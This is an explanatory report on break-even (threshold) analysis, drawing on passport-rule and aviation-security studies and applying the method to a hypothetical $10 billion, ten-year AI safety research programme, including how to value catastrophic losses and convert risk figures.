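# Break-even analysis for large AI safety investments

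## What break-even analysis is and where it comes from

Break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, is used to judge a spending programme or regulation when nobody can say with confidence how much good it will do. The analyst works out how much good it would have to do for its benefits to equal its cost, then considers whether that much is plausible. Governments have used the method mainly for rules whose benefits are hard to count, and some of the clearest examples come from counterterrorism. It suits AI safety for much the same reason. AI safety here means research and other work meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity. A government considering spending $10 billion on such work cannot look up the chance of a catastrophe or the share of that chance the money would remove, but it can calculate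 what those numbers would have to be for the spending to break even.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Break-even analysis is a small change to ordinary cost-benefit analysis and uses most of the same methods. In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst lists everything a project would use up and yield, puts a money value on each item as far as possible, and subtracts the costs from the benefits. If the result is positive, the project makes society better off by about that amount. Most items need some conversion before the analyst can subtract them.

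HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, converts uncertain outcomes into expected values by multiplying each value that a cost or benefit might take by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a flood would do £50 million of damage and has a 2% chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is £1 million a year, and a wall that halved the chance would be worth £500,000 a year (author's own arithmetic). An analyst who always planned for the most likely outcome would never build the wall, because in 49 years out of 50 there is no flood. HM Treasury also warns that the usual ranges around a central estimate often miss rare and extreme outcomes, such as a pandemic.

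Costs and benefits also fall in different years. People generally prefer benefits sooner and costs later, so analysts use a discount rate to reduce future amounts to their present value. HM Treasury's standard rate is 3.5% a year after inflation for the first thirty years. At that rate, £1,000 of benefit five years from now has a present value of £842. A small change in the rate makes a large difference to the present value of benefits many decades away.

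Deaths are the most awkward item to value. Economists look at what people accept for small changes in risk, rather than for certain death. They often use wages, since dangerous jobs tend to pay somewhat more than similar safe ones. If workers want an extra $600 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, then 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million for one expected death, and $6 million is the value of a statistical life (author's own arithmetic). *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007), a study from the American research organisation RAND, used $3 million, which was typical at the US Department of Transportation, and $6 million, which was typical at the Environmental Protection Agency. Adding up medical bills and lost output gives about $1.1 million per death. That method leaves out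 most of what being alive is worth to the person, and LaTourrette and Willis treat it as a lower bound.

With everything in present money, the net present value is the benefits minus the costs, and a positive figure counts in the project's favour.

### Solving for the unknown

An analyst ordinarily calculates a result from the inputs. In a break-even analysis, the analyst instead sets the result to zero and solves for one unknown input. The solution is that input's break-even value, which British officials call a switching value.

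A small case in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows the step. Option Willow is an imaginary scheme to improve a public service. It needs £2 million at the start and runs for five years, with benefits worth £3,540,000 in present value and running costs worth £958,000. The net present value is therefore about £582,000. Now suppose that nobody quite trusts the £2 million. Setting the net value to zero and rearranging gives:

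break-even initial cost = £3,540,000 − £958,000 = £2,582,000

Willow pays for itself as long as the initial cost stays below that figure, which allows an overrun of 29%. The same calculation works for any other input. For example, the benefits could fall about 16% short of the forecast and Willow would still break even (both percentages are the author's own calculations).

An analyst can judge whether a 29% margin is enough only by comparing it with how similar projects have turned out. HM Treasury expects departments to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of planners to underestimate costs. Its upper-bound correction for unusual civil engineering projects is 66% of the capital cost. A 29% margin would be thin if Willow were a project of that kind, but it might be ample for a routine purchase.

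Calculating the break-even value is easy algebra. The hard part is comparing it with whatever evidence exists about the true value, though this requires less knowledge than estimating the true value would. If the break-even value is 2%, for example, an analyst can be sure that the true value exceeds it without knowing whether the true value is 5% or 40%. But if the plausible range runs from 1% to 3%, the analyst has learned which number matters but still doesn't know whether it exceeds 2%.

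### Threshold analysis in government guidance

In the United States, Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to assess both the costs and the benefits of a proposed regulation, and to adopt it only if they determine, with reasons, that the benefits justify the costs. *Circular A-4* (2023), guidance to agencies from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), quotes this requirement. The order also states that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify, and an agency can hardly show that a benefit justifies a cost when it has no figure for the benefit.

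In its 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to use threshold analysis when the effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The agency works out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. To justify a rule on rear visibility in cars, the Department of Transportation pointed to benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own children. In a case like this, a threshold analysis shows how much those benefits would have to be worth for the rule to break even, and readers can judge the figure for themselves.

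The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force again. OMB replaced it with a long revision in November 2023, which the new administration rescinded in January 2025. Federal spending programmes come under a separate document, Circular A-94. OMB revoked the 2023 version of that circular in April 2025 and restored the one from October 1992 (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025). A federal AI safety programme would be spending rather than regulation, so A-94 is the closer fit, though OMB's instruction on threshold analysis is in A-4. OMB treats the break-even value as one of several aids to judgement, while some legal scholars would let it settle nearly every case in which the numbers are incomplete.

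The British guidance is firmer about when to do the calculation. HM Treasury expects officials to calculate switching values for at least their preferred option and to present them with the rest of the appraisal. It also recommends switching values for benefits that have no price, and it generally counts effects on national security among these. Officials can estimate how much such a benefit would need to be worth for the proposal to break even, and should then use past evidence to explain whether that value is likely. There is plenty of past evidence for roads and hospitals but much less for terrorism, and American analysts have had to work out what to do without it.

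### The passport rule

Until the late 2000s, US citizens could come home by land from Canada or Mexico without showing a passport. A 2004 law required the Department of Homeland Security to check travellers' identity and citizenship more reliably. The department's border agency and the State Department then proposed a rule, part of the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, that would require a passport or an equivalent card. LaTourrette and Willis (2007) examined whether the rule was worth its cost, and published the study in *Risk Analysis* the next year (Willis and LaTourrette 2008).

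The cost was easier to estimate than the benefit. A consulting firm estimated that the agency's preferred version would cost $360 million a year, counting the price of the documents, the trips that people would no longer take, and the government's expenses. For the benefit, LaTourrette and Willis needed the expected yearly loss from terrorism in the United States, which they took from a model that a private company, Risk Management Solutions, had built for insurers. The model covers dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets. Experts estimate the probabilities in a structured exercise twice a year, and the damage is calculated with physical models. At its standard setting, the model gave an average of 450 deaths and $1.3 billion of property damage a year. With deaths and injuries converted into money, the total yearly loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion.

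Nobody knew what share of that loss the rule would prevent, so they solved for it:

required risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected yearly loss without it

With a cost of $360 million and an expected loss from terrorism of $2.7 to $5.2 billion, the rule had to remove between 7% and 13% of the country's terrorism risk to break even. If the expected loss had been less than $360 million, the required reduction would have exceeded 100%, and even eliminating the risk would not have justified the rule on these grounds.

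The answer moved a good deal with the inputs. LaTourrette and Willis halved and doubled the standard risk level and tried several ways of valuing casualties. Some of the required reductions were:

| Method of valuing casualties | Half the standard risk | Standard risk | Double the standard risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost output only | 35% | 17% | 8.7% |
| Willingness to pay, $3 million per statistical life | 26% | 13% | 6.6% |
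| Quality of life, $6 million per statistical life | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

The requirement varies tenfold across the table, even though the rule and its cost stay the same. The insurers' model excluded government buildings, victims who were not at work and indirect economic damage, so the true loss was probably higher and the requirement lower. The cost figure may have missed trade lost with Canada and Mexico, which would raise the requirement.

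LaTourrette and Willis make clear that this analysis shows what the rule needs to achieve, without predicting what it will achieve. The 10% requirement is more demanding than it may sound because it applies to all the terrorism risk in the model, including attacks by people who never cross a land border. It is far from obvious that a document check could meet it.

They also did the calculation for a single catastrophic scenario, a nuclear detonation, which caused an average loss of $42 billion in the model. Using a slightly higher cost for the rule, $425 million a year, they found that it would pay for itself if it prevented one detonation every hundred years. For the worst detonation in the model, with a loss of $625 billion, preventing one every 1,400 years would be enough. This version of the calculation most resembles the AI case, and it shows how quickly the required rate falls towards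 levels no one can observe when the loss is very large. It also leaves out how likely a detonation is.

### Cockpit barriers and air marshals

In the passport study, experts supplied the probability of attack and the effectiveness of the rule was the blank. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, did the reverse. They estimated how well each security measure worked and solved for the attack probability, which they then left to decision-makers to judge with expert advice. Their condition was:

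required attack probability = yearly cost of the measure ÷ (loss from an attack × reduction in risk)

They considered a repeat of September 11, 2001, in which hijackers seize an airliner and fly it into a building. They put the loss at $50 billion, roughly midway between $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. To estimate the reduction in risk, they gave each existing layer of security, from intelligence work to locked cockpit doors, a rough chance of stopping a hijacking, and concluded that together the layers would foil about 93% of attempts. They could therefore credit a new measure only with stopping some or all of the remaining 7% or so.

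One candidate was a light secondary barrier that blocks access to the cockpit while its door is open in flight. Fitting the whole US fleet would cost about $13.5 million a year. If the barrier worked as well as the hardened door, the share of attempts foiled would rise from 93% to 98%. The barrier would then pay for itself if the chance of an otherwise successful attack exceeded 0.5% a year, or one attack every 200 years.

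The result for the Federal Air Marshal Service was very different. The service cost $1.2 billion a year, including the seats that airlines gave up, and by most outside estimates its armed officers rode on fewer than 5% of flights. Stewart and Mueller credited it with a gain of about one percentage point, so it needed 2.4 otherwise successful attacks a year to break even. Their unrounded best estimate of the gain was 0.6 points, which would raise the requirement to four attacks a year (author's own arithmetic).

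These results held when the inputs changed. The barrier needed only a 4.5% yearly chance of attack to break even under the least favourable combination of loss and effectiveness tested, while the marshals needed 30% even under the most favourable one.

A record with few or no attempts can rule out a high rate of attempts, but it is little help in telling one low rate from another. The air marshals' threshold of 2.4 attempts a year means two dozen in a decade, and so many plots would be hard to miss even if other layers of security stopped nearly all of them. A decade without signs of them would therefore be strong evidence that the air marshals fall short of breaking even. The barrier's threshold is much harder to test this way. If the yearly chance of an attempt were exactly 0.5%, a decade with no attempts would still have a probability of 95%, and such a decade would also be very likely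 if the true chance were ten times smaller (author's own arithmetic).

The same two researchers had earlier applied the method to the whole increase in American homeland security spending after 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, concluded that the extra money would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year, each doing $100 million of damage. Nieman Watchdog published the inputs, which were $75 billion a year of additional spending and the damage that the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have done. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million gives 750 attacks, so the published figure implies that the extra spending removed 45% of the risk (author's own arithmetic). If each attack did $1 billion of damage, the requirement would drop to 167 a year, still nearly one every two days. Both thresholds are so far from experience that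 a tenfold difference in the assumed loss doesn't change the conclusion.

### Why AI safety spending invites the same treatment

Anyone weighing a large AI safety programme is in roughly the same position as these analysts, but with less information. The cost is roughly known. The size of the loss is debatable, though the value of a statistical life provides a starting point for estimating it. People who have thought hard about the probability of a catastrophe disagree about it, and their estimates span a much wider range than the half-to-double range in the passport study.

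No historical record exists to settle the dispute. Stewart and Mueller could use the measured losses from September 11, and the following years gave them some idea of how often people attempted further attacks. AI systems have been involved in real incidents, but an AI catastrophe on the scale at issue has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to measure its frequency or damage. Its absence so far is weak evidence for the same reason that a decade without an event is weak evidence about a 0.5% yearly risk. It may be even weaker because AI systems change from year to year, and past systems were less capable than the ones people worry about.

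The effectiveness of the spending is uncertain too. An engineer can test a cockpit barrier before anyone buys six thousand of them, but a research programme may fail, and nobody has a tested figure for how much a successful one would reduce catastrophic risk. An analyst of AI safety spending therefore often has to work with two unknown quantities, while the aviation study had only one.

Under those conditions a break-even value is easier to defend than an estimate. Two people who put the risk at 1% and at 20% will not agree on what a programme is worth, but if the break-even value turns out to be 0.1%, they can agree that it is worth its cost. The method also requires analysts to consider probability. Mueller and Stewart complained that homeland security officials dwelt on the consequences of an attack and ignored its likelihood, which can make almost any expense look justified. The temptation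 to do this is stronger with AI, because extinction is worse than any consequence they considered. RAND has since applied a test of this kind to a $10 billion AI safety programme. Any such test has to start with an exact statement of what the money buys and what counts as breaking even.

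## Stating the investment and its break-even condition

The running example is a hypothetical government programme that spends $10 billion on AI safety research over ten years. Two analysts who agree on that description could still calculate break-even thresholds that differ by a factor of ten if they disagree about what would happen without the programme, whose losses count, or what to include in the cost.

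### The programme and its baseline

An analyst needs to know what the money buys and when. For example, the New Lines Institute (2026) proposes $1.5 billion over five years for research on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, in uses where failure would endanger people. The $10 billion programme would be broader and might cover the topics that *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends for federal funding: evaluating unexpected behaviour in AI systems, securing the hardware they run on, and preparing for a world with many advanced AI agents. At $1 billion a year, it would be a large addition to federal research and development on AI, which totals well under $4 billion a year according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority*.

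The baseline is what would happen without the programme, and it already includes some safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research (building more powerful models). Even when the company develops AI at full speed, it uses 5% of its computing power for safety research.

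Philanthropists also fund some research, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers their funding too limited and wants the federal government to contribute. It claims that federal medical research increased innovation in biotechnology without crowding out private investment. But AI companies might cut $3 billion from their own safety budgets if they expected public research to give them safety techniques for free. Total spending on safety research would then rise by only $7 billion, and the analyst should base the programme's effectiveness on that increase.

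Other policies can also change the baseline. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, recommends that policymakers shape market incentives so that companies bear more of the costs and benefits of AI safety. If that worked, companies would presumably do more safety work on their own, leaving less risk for a public programme to remove.

### Period and standpoint

The period has to be long enough for the research to produce results. If a usable technique takes six years to develop, a five-year analysis includes most of the cost and none of the benefit. The period can also change how large a cost looks. Under one policy in Gan's model, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path after that delay. Customers lose 13% of the value of the company's services when the loss is measured over five years, but 100% when it is measured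 over the first two. The running example uses a ten-year period for every quantity.

The analyst must also decide whether to count gains and losses for one country or for the whole world. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper on national AI strategy, Jackson (2026) describes several futures by their global benefits and costs, and cautions that individual nations could fare very differently in each. Either choice is defensible if the analyst applies it consistently to the cost, the catastrophe and the benefits of AI.

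### What belongs in the cost

The cost, C, is the present value of everything the programme uses up, whoever pays for it. The obvious part is the appropriation, the money the legislature votes for the programme. If the government spends it over several years, the analyst has to discount it. OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* notes that Circular A-4 requires rates of both 3% and 7%. For example, $1 billion spent at the end of each year for ten years has a present value of $8.5 billion at 3% and $7.0 billion at 7% (author's arithmetic). To keep the numbers simple, the running example treats the $10 billion as already discounted.

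The appropriation includes the researchers' salaries, so adding their pay would count it twice. But the appropriation may not cover the full value of the work they would otherwise have done. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute cites an estimate from Congress's Joint Economic Committee that federally funded research returns 25% to 40% a year. If the programme hired people away from research that productive, society would lose more than their salaries.

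Computing power raises the same problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares two ways to free up extra computing power for safety, taking it from customers or from capability research. Customers lose services in the first case and wait longer for better products in the second. If the programme rents computing power at the market price, the rent should cover most of this loss. If the government instead orders companies to set computing power aside, the loss still occurs but does not appear in a budget.

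Raising the money through taxes discourages some work and investment, so each dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. The 2023 version of OMB's *Circular A-94*, since revoked, had a separate section on this extra cost. If it were, for illustration, 25 cents per dollar, C would rise from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. The choice of tax also matters. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, could fund safety research (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), but it would also make AI more expensive to use.

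Delay could cost more than everything else combined. If AI use is worth $5 trillion over the period, a delay that costs users only 0.2% of that value adds $10 billion, doubling C. The cheapest policy of its kind in Gan's main scenario devotes the first seven and a half months to safety research and gives up 4.1% of five-year service value. The same percentage of $5 trillion would be $205 billion (author's own arithmetic). Ordinary research grants would not halt a company's other work, so their delay cost might be close to zero.

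People also disagree about how much would be lost through a deliberate slowdown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States may lose little or no speed overall, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. This argument mainly concerns the race between the two countries, and customers could still lose by waiting even if the United States kept its lead.

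### The condition and its rearrangements

Without the programme, a catastrophe has probability p and would do damage worth L, so the expected loss is p × L. The programme removes a fraction r of that probability. This fraction is an average over success and failure: research with a one-in-five chance of halving the risk, and otherwise no effect, has an r of 10%. The remaining probability is p × (1 − r), and the expected loss falls by:

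p × L − p × (1 − r) × L = p × r × L

The programme may also make AI more trustworthy and so increase its useful adoption. AI use would be worth B without the programme and B × (1 + a) with it, a gain of a × B. The programme at least breaks even when the two gains together cover its cost:

p × r × L + a × B ≥ C

If L is $1 trillion and the analyst ignores adoption, the $10 billion programme breaks even at an absolute risk reduction, p × r, of one percentage point ($10 billion ÷ $1 trillion). A fall from 10% to 9% would be enough, as would a fall from 3% to 2%. If B is $5 trillion and the analyst ignores catastrophe, the programme would have to raise the benefits of AI use by 0.2% ($10 billion ÷ $5 trillion) to break even.

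The analyst can solve for any of the other quantities in the same way. Each result below comes from applying the formula to the values in the third column, with C at $10 billion except in the last row (author's own arithmetic).

| Unknown | Break-even value | Values assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction, p × r | (C − a × B) ÷ L | L = $1 trillion, a = 0 | 1 percentage point |
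| Effectiveness, r | (C − a × B) ÷ (p × L) | p = 10%, L = $1 trillion, a = 0 | 10% |
| Baseline risk, p | (C − a × B) ÷ (r × L) | r = 5%, L = $1 trillion, a = 0 | 20% |
| Loss, L | (C − a × B) ÷ (p × r) | p = 10%, r = 5%, a = 0 | $2 trillion |
| Adoption effect, a | (C − p × r × L) ÷ B | B = $5 trillion, r = 0 | 0.2% |
| Benefits of AI use, B | (C − p × r × L) ÷ a | a = 0.1%, r = 0 | $10 trillion |
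| Highest justified cost, C | p × r × L + a × B | p = 10%, r = 5%, L = $1 trillion, a = 0 | $5 billion |

As with the passport rule, the required effectiveness exceeds 100% when the expected loss is too small. If L is $1 trillion and the baseline risk is only 0.5%, the required effectiveness is 200%. The larger one benefit is, the less the other has to contribute. If better adoption is worth $4 billion, risk reduction only has to cover the remaining $6 billion, and the required reduction falls to 0.6 percentage points.

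The same algebra can be applied to Gan's model. Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk without converting one into the other. The policy that gives up 13% of five-year service value leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Dividing 13% by the 67-point reduction gives the break-even condition, which is that a catastrophe would do damage worth about 19% of five-year service value. This figure is rough because Gan assumes less productive safety research when calculating the 8% than when calculating the 75%. It also depends heavily on the baseline risk. If the risk at full speed were 1% and the policy removed the same share of it, the damage would have to be worth nearly 15 times five-year service value (this report's own arithmetic).

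### Annual and cumulative risk

Forecasters give risks per month, per year or per century. The cost in the running example covers ten years, so p has to cover ten years as well. If the yearly probability, q, stays constant, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − q)ⁿ. The cumulative probability is therefore:

p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A yearly risk of 1% becomes 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over ten years. Conversely, a risk of p over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of q = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n), so a ten-year risk of 10% is 1.05% a year. Adding up the yearly risks works tolerably well over short periods, but over 120 years a yearly risk of 1% would add up to an impossible 120%, while compounding gives 70% (author's own arithmetic).

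Confusing the yearly probability with the ten-year one can make the required effectiveness wrong by a factor of about ten. With L at $1 trillion, an analyst who compares the yearly 1% with the full $10 billion will conclude that the programme must eliminate the risk entirely. With the ten-year probability of 9.6%, it must remove about 10.5% of the risk. The opposite mistake, comparing the ten-year risk with a single year's $1 billion, makes the requirement look ten times too easy. An analyst can catch either mistake by doing the calculation once for a single year and once for the whole decade. The required effectiveness should be about the same both times, and a tenfold gap means that one calculation mixes yearly and ten-year figures.

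Monthly figures are even easier to misread. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed limiting the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example to 1% a month. Gan converts monthly rates using the hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Hazards can be added, so a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Five companies at that level would create a 45% risk over the year if their risks were independent (author's own arithmetic).

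All these conversions assume that risk builds up over time, which may be only partly true of AI. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of moving to a more capable model, which depends on how far capability advances. If nearly all the danger came from moving to more capable models, developing AI at half the speed would roughly halve the yearly risk without making it any safer to reach a given capability. An analyst looking only at yearly figures could mistake this delay for a permanent reduction in risk. It would be better to state p as the risk incurred in reaching a particular capability than as the risk before a particular date.

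When the research starts to work also affects r. If the yearly risk is 1% and the programme cuts it by 20% starting after four years, the ten-year risk falls from 9.6% to 8.5%, so r is only about 12% (author's own arithmetic).

### Other errors in the set-up

"The programme cuts the risk by 10%" can mean that a 5% risk falls to 4.5%, or that it falls by ten percentage points. With L at $1 trillion, a half-point reduction is worth $5 billion and a ten-point reduction is worth $100 billion. Confusing the two is easy to spot here, because a 5% risk cannot fall by ten points, but it is harder to notice when the baseline is high. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* assumes that a twelve-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That is a fall of 35 percentage points, 47% of the baseline risk, or 63% of the cumulative hazard (these three figures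 were calculated for this report). Only the 35-point figure equals p × r in the break-even condition.

Comparing a national cost with a global loss overstates a programme's value to the country paying for it. Suppose the $1 trillion is the world's loss and that country would bear a quarter of it. If the country counts only its own losses, L is $250 billion and the required risk reduction rises from one percentage point to four. An analyst can catch this error by imagining every country doing the same calculation. Their losses should add up to the world's loss, and they will total far more if each country claims the whole trillion. A government may still choose to count harm to foreigners, but it should then count costs to foreigners too, including any delay to the AI products they use.

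Double counting is most likely where accidents reduce the benefits of AI. Jackson argues that the value of AI depends on how much of its benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, and expects many incidents well short of catastrophe. An analyst can subtract the cost of those smaller incidents when estimating B. But suppose an AI failure shuts down a power grid and does $200 billion of damage. If the analyst includes that event in L and also subtracts it from B, the analysis credits a programme twice for preventing it. To check for this, the analyst can set p to zero and estimate the adoption effect, a, again. If a falls, part of it was avoided catastrophe. Similarly, an analyst who has included a delay in C should not also use it to lower a.

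## Valuing the catastrophe and the risk reduction required

Definitions of an AI catastrophe range from at least $1 billion of damage to the death of everyone alive, a loss more than a million times larger even if each life is valued at only $1 million. For a $10 billion programme, the choice of definition can change the required risk reduction by the same factor, so the analyst has to decide what L stands for before debating probabilities.

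### Pricing events that have not happened

*Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (October 2025), by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, applies break-even reasoning to disasters ranging from industrial accidents through "9/11s" to extinction. A summary on RAND's topic page *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks* describes the question as what must be true for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth the cost. Jackson and Frelinger priced AI incidents that had not yet happened by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Jackson later summarised the resulting scenarios as costing anywhere from millions of dollars to billions or more.

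One event of this kind is the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. The cybersecurity firm released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and left them unable to restart. Staff had to repair them by hand while airlines and other businesses halted operations. The failure cost US firms more than $5 billion and about $13 billion worldwide. AI was not involved, but an AI agent with permission to change software at thousands of companies could plausibly do similar damage.

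Analogies work well at this end of the scale because past incidents have recorded costs, but those costs still need some adjustment. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis of AI-powered cyberattacks, lists what a data breach cost the credit firm Equifax: $221.5 million in the short term, $575 million to $700 million in legal settlements, and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. The total is about $1.8 billion or more, but society did not lose all of it. Settlements move money from a company to other people, and the security improvements presumably bought some security. Using a company's losses as L will therefore often overstate the damage to the country, unless the incident also disrupted customers and suppliers whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts.

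Jackson places all of these scenarios well below the level of a national or global catastrophe. Above that level the analogies are weaker, but losses can also be estimated the way insurers do for terrorism. Each year, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks them to estimate total losses from attacks that have never happened. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* gives examples, including a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta and a cyberattack that disables several cloud-computing platforms at once, along with the hospital records and financial transactions that depend on them. People who know what a hospital or a port loses when it stops working could make similar estimates for AI, even without a past AI disaster. The estimates depend on the instructions, though. For one scenario in 2024, insurers could limit workers' compensation losses to the medical expenses of employees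 in the affected area, leaving out lost wages and death payments.

Published definitions of catastrophe provide a few more reference values, though they are less consistent than they look. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says in the Harvard Gazette article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that they took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. At $10 million per statistical life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, half the damage threshold.

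A survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech, a research group, defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A million deaths at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial criterion (author's own arithmetic). Someone who takes a probability from this survey therefore can't tell whether to multiply it by $100 billion or by $10 trillion. It is safer to grade events by severity first and give each grade its own probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does the grading for cases in which people lose control of an AI system, using three degrees of severity, with the mildest set below the economic threshold of the US national risk assessment.

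### The required reduction at each level of loss

If the analyst ignores adoption, the programme breaks even when the absolute risk reduction, p × r, equals $10 billion divided by the loss, L. The table applies this formula to five losses. Its last two columns give the effectiveness, r, that the programme would need if the baseline risk over ten years, p, were 10% or 1% (author's own arithmetic).

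| Event used to set the loss | L | Required absolute risk reduction | Required r if p = 10% | Required r if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure as costly as CrowdStrike's, worldwide | $13 billion | 77 percentage points | Impossible | Impossible |
| An attack like those on the World Trade Center | $100 billion | 10 points | 100% | Impossible |
| 100,000 deaths at $10 million each | $1 trillion | 1 point | 10% | 100% |
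| 1 million deaths at $10 million each | $10 trillion | 0.1 point | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths of all 330 million Americans at $10 million each | $3.3 quadrillion | About 0.0003 points | 0.003% | 0.03% |

The $100 billion figure is the one Stewart and Mueller used for a World Trade Center attack. At that loss, the programme would have to eliminate a 10% risk completely to break even, which hardly anyone would expect of research. At $10 trillion, it would have to remove a hundredth of the same risk. Two people considering the same programme and the same probability can therefore disagree about funding it merely because one has in mind a very bad terrorist attack and the other a very bad pandemic.

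An analyst doesn't have to pick a single row. If the events are separate, the expected losses add up, and the condition becomes:

p₁ × r₁ × L₁ + p₂ × r₂ × L₂ + p₃ × r₃ × L₃ ≥ C

Suppose, for illustration, that the ten-year risk is 5% for a $100 billion event, 0.5% for a $10 trillion event and 0.01% for the death of every American. The expected losses are $5 billion, $50 billion and $330 billion. A programme that reduced all three risks by the same proportion would break even at a 2.6% reduction, or 18% without the extinction case (author's own arithmetic). The extinction case is the least likely but provides 86% of the expected loss, so readers who doubt its estimate can use the 18% figure. The probabilities must also refer to separate ranges of loss. "More than $100 billion" includes extinction, so adding the probabilities of the two would count extinction twice.

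Jackson and Frelinger's interest in mitigation and response, as well as prevention, also affects the formula. Prevention lowers the probability of a catastrophe, while a vaccine stockpile or a manual backup for the power grid lowers the damage once something has gone wrong. If a programme removes a fraction r of the probability and a fraction s of the damage, the expected loss falls by:

p × L × [1 − (1 − r) × (1 − s)]

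With a 10% risk of a $1 trillion loss, a programme that cuts both the probability and the size of the loss by 5% saves an expected $9.75 billion, just short of breaking even (author's own arithmetic). For mid-sized disasters, spending on response may be easier to justify than spending on prevention, because emergency planners can test a backup system before anyone needs it. Response spending has no value against extinction, where only prevention helps.

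### Smaller incidents as an annual loss

A single failure of CrowdStrike's size can't justify a $10 billion programme, but such failures can happen more than once. Using p understates the expected loss from repeated failures, because p is the chance of at least one and leaves out any later ones. If a $5 billion failure has a 20% chance of happening in any given year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 89%, which gives an expected loss of about $4.5 billion. But an average decade would have two such failures, so the expected loss is $10 billion before discounting (author's own arithmetic).

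Analysts should therefore treat frequent incidents as an expected annual loss, the number expected each year multiplied by their average cost. If the United States had one $5 billion failure every two years and twenty smaller ones a year at $50 million each, it would lose an average of $3.5 billion a year. Over ten years at a 3% discount rate, the present value of these losses is about $30 billion. The programme would have to prevent a third of them to break even on this benefit alone.

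A one-third reduction in risk would be hard to achieve. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many parts that interact unpredictably and leave operators little time to react. Jackson expects AI to make existing systems more like this, since agents act quickly and companies are connecting them to networks that are already complicated. Businesses that use AI would have to adopt many of the remedies he suggests, such as limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour, and better-behaved models would make only some of these remedies unnecessary. To illustrate how a country might benefit from managing AI accidents better than its rivals, he assumes that its incident costs are only 5% lower, a figure he did not measure.

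At 5%, the programme would save $1.5 billion of the $30 billion. Catastrophe reduction would have to cover the remaining $8.5 billion, and the required risk reduction at a $1 trillion loss would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.85 (author's own arithmetic). Preventing ordinary incidents therefore strengthens the case for the programme a little, but is far from enough to justify it alone.

### The value of a statistical life when everyone could die

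The last row of the table gives by far the easiest requirement, but it depends on the questionable step of extending the value of a statistical life to human extinction. Economists measure that value from choices about small risks. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* starts with airbags, which add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If the airbags cost $400 and the buyer's value of a statistical life is $10 million, they are worth buying if they lower the buyer's chance of death by at least 1 in 25,000 (author's own arithmetic). People make choices like this all the time, but nobody has ever paid in a market to avoid the end of humanity.

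The problem with scaling up appears well before the risk reaches 100%. Klement on Investing's *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, a commentary on work by the economist Charles Jones, applies the $10 million figure to a 1% reduction in one person's risk of death and gets $100,000. Many people would like to pay that but don't have it. For 330 million Americans, the total would be $33 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Americans could never raise the full $3.3 quadrillion, which is about a hundred times annual output (author's own arithmetic), so it can't be the amount they would pay to escape certain extinction.

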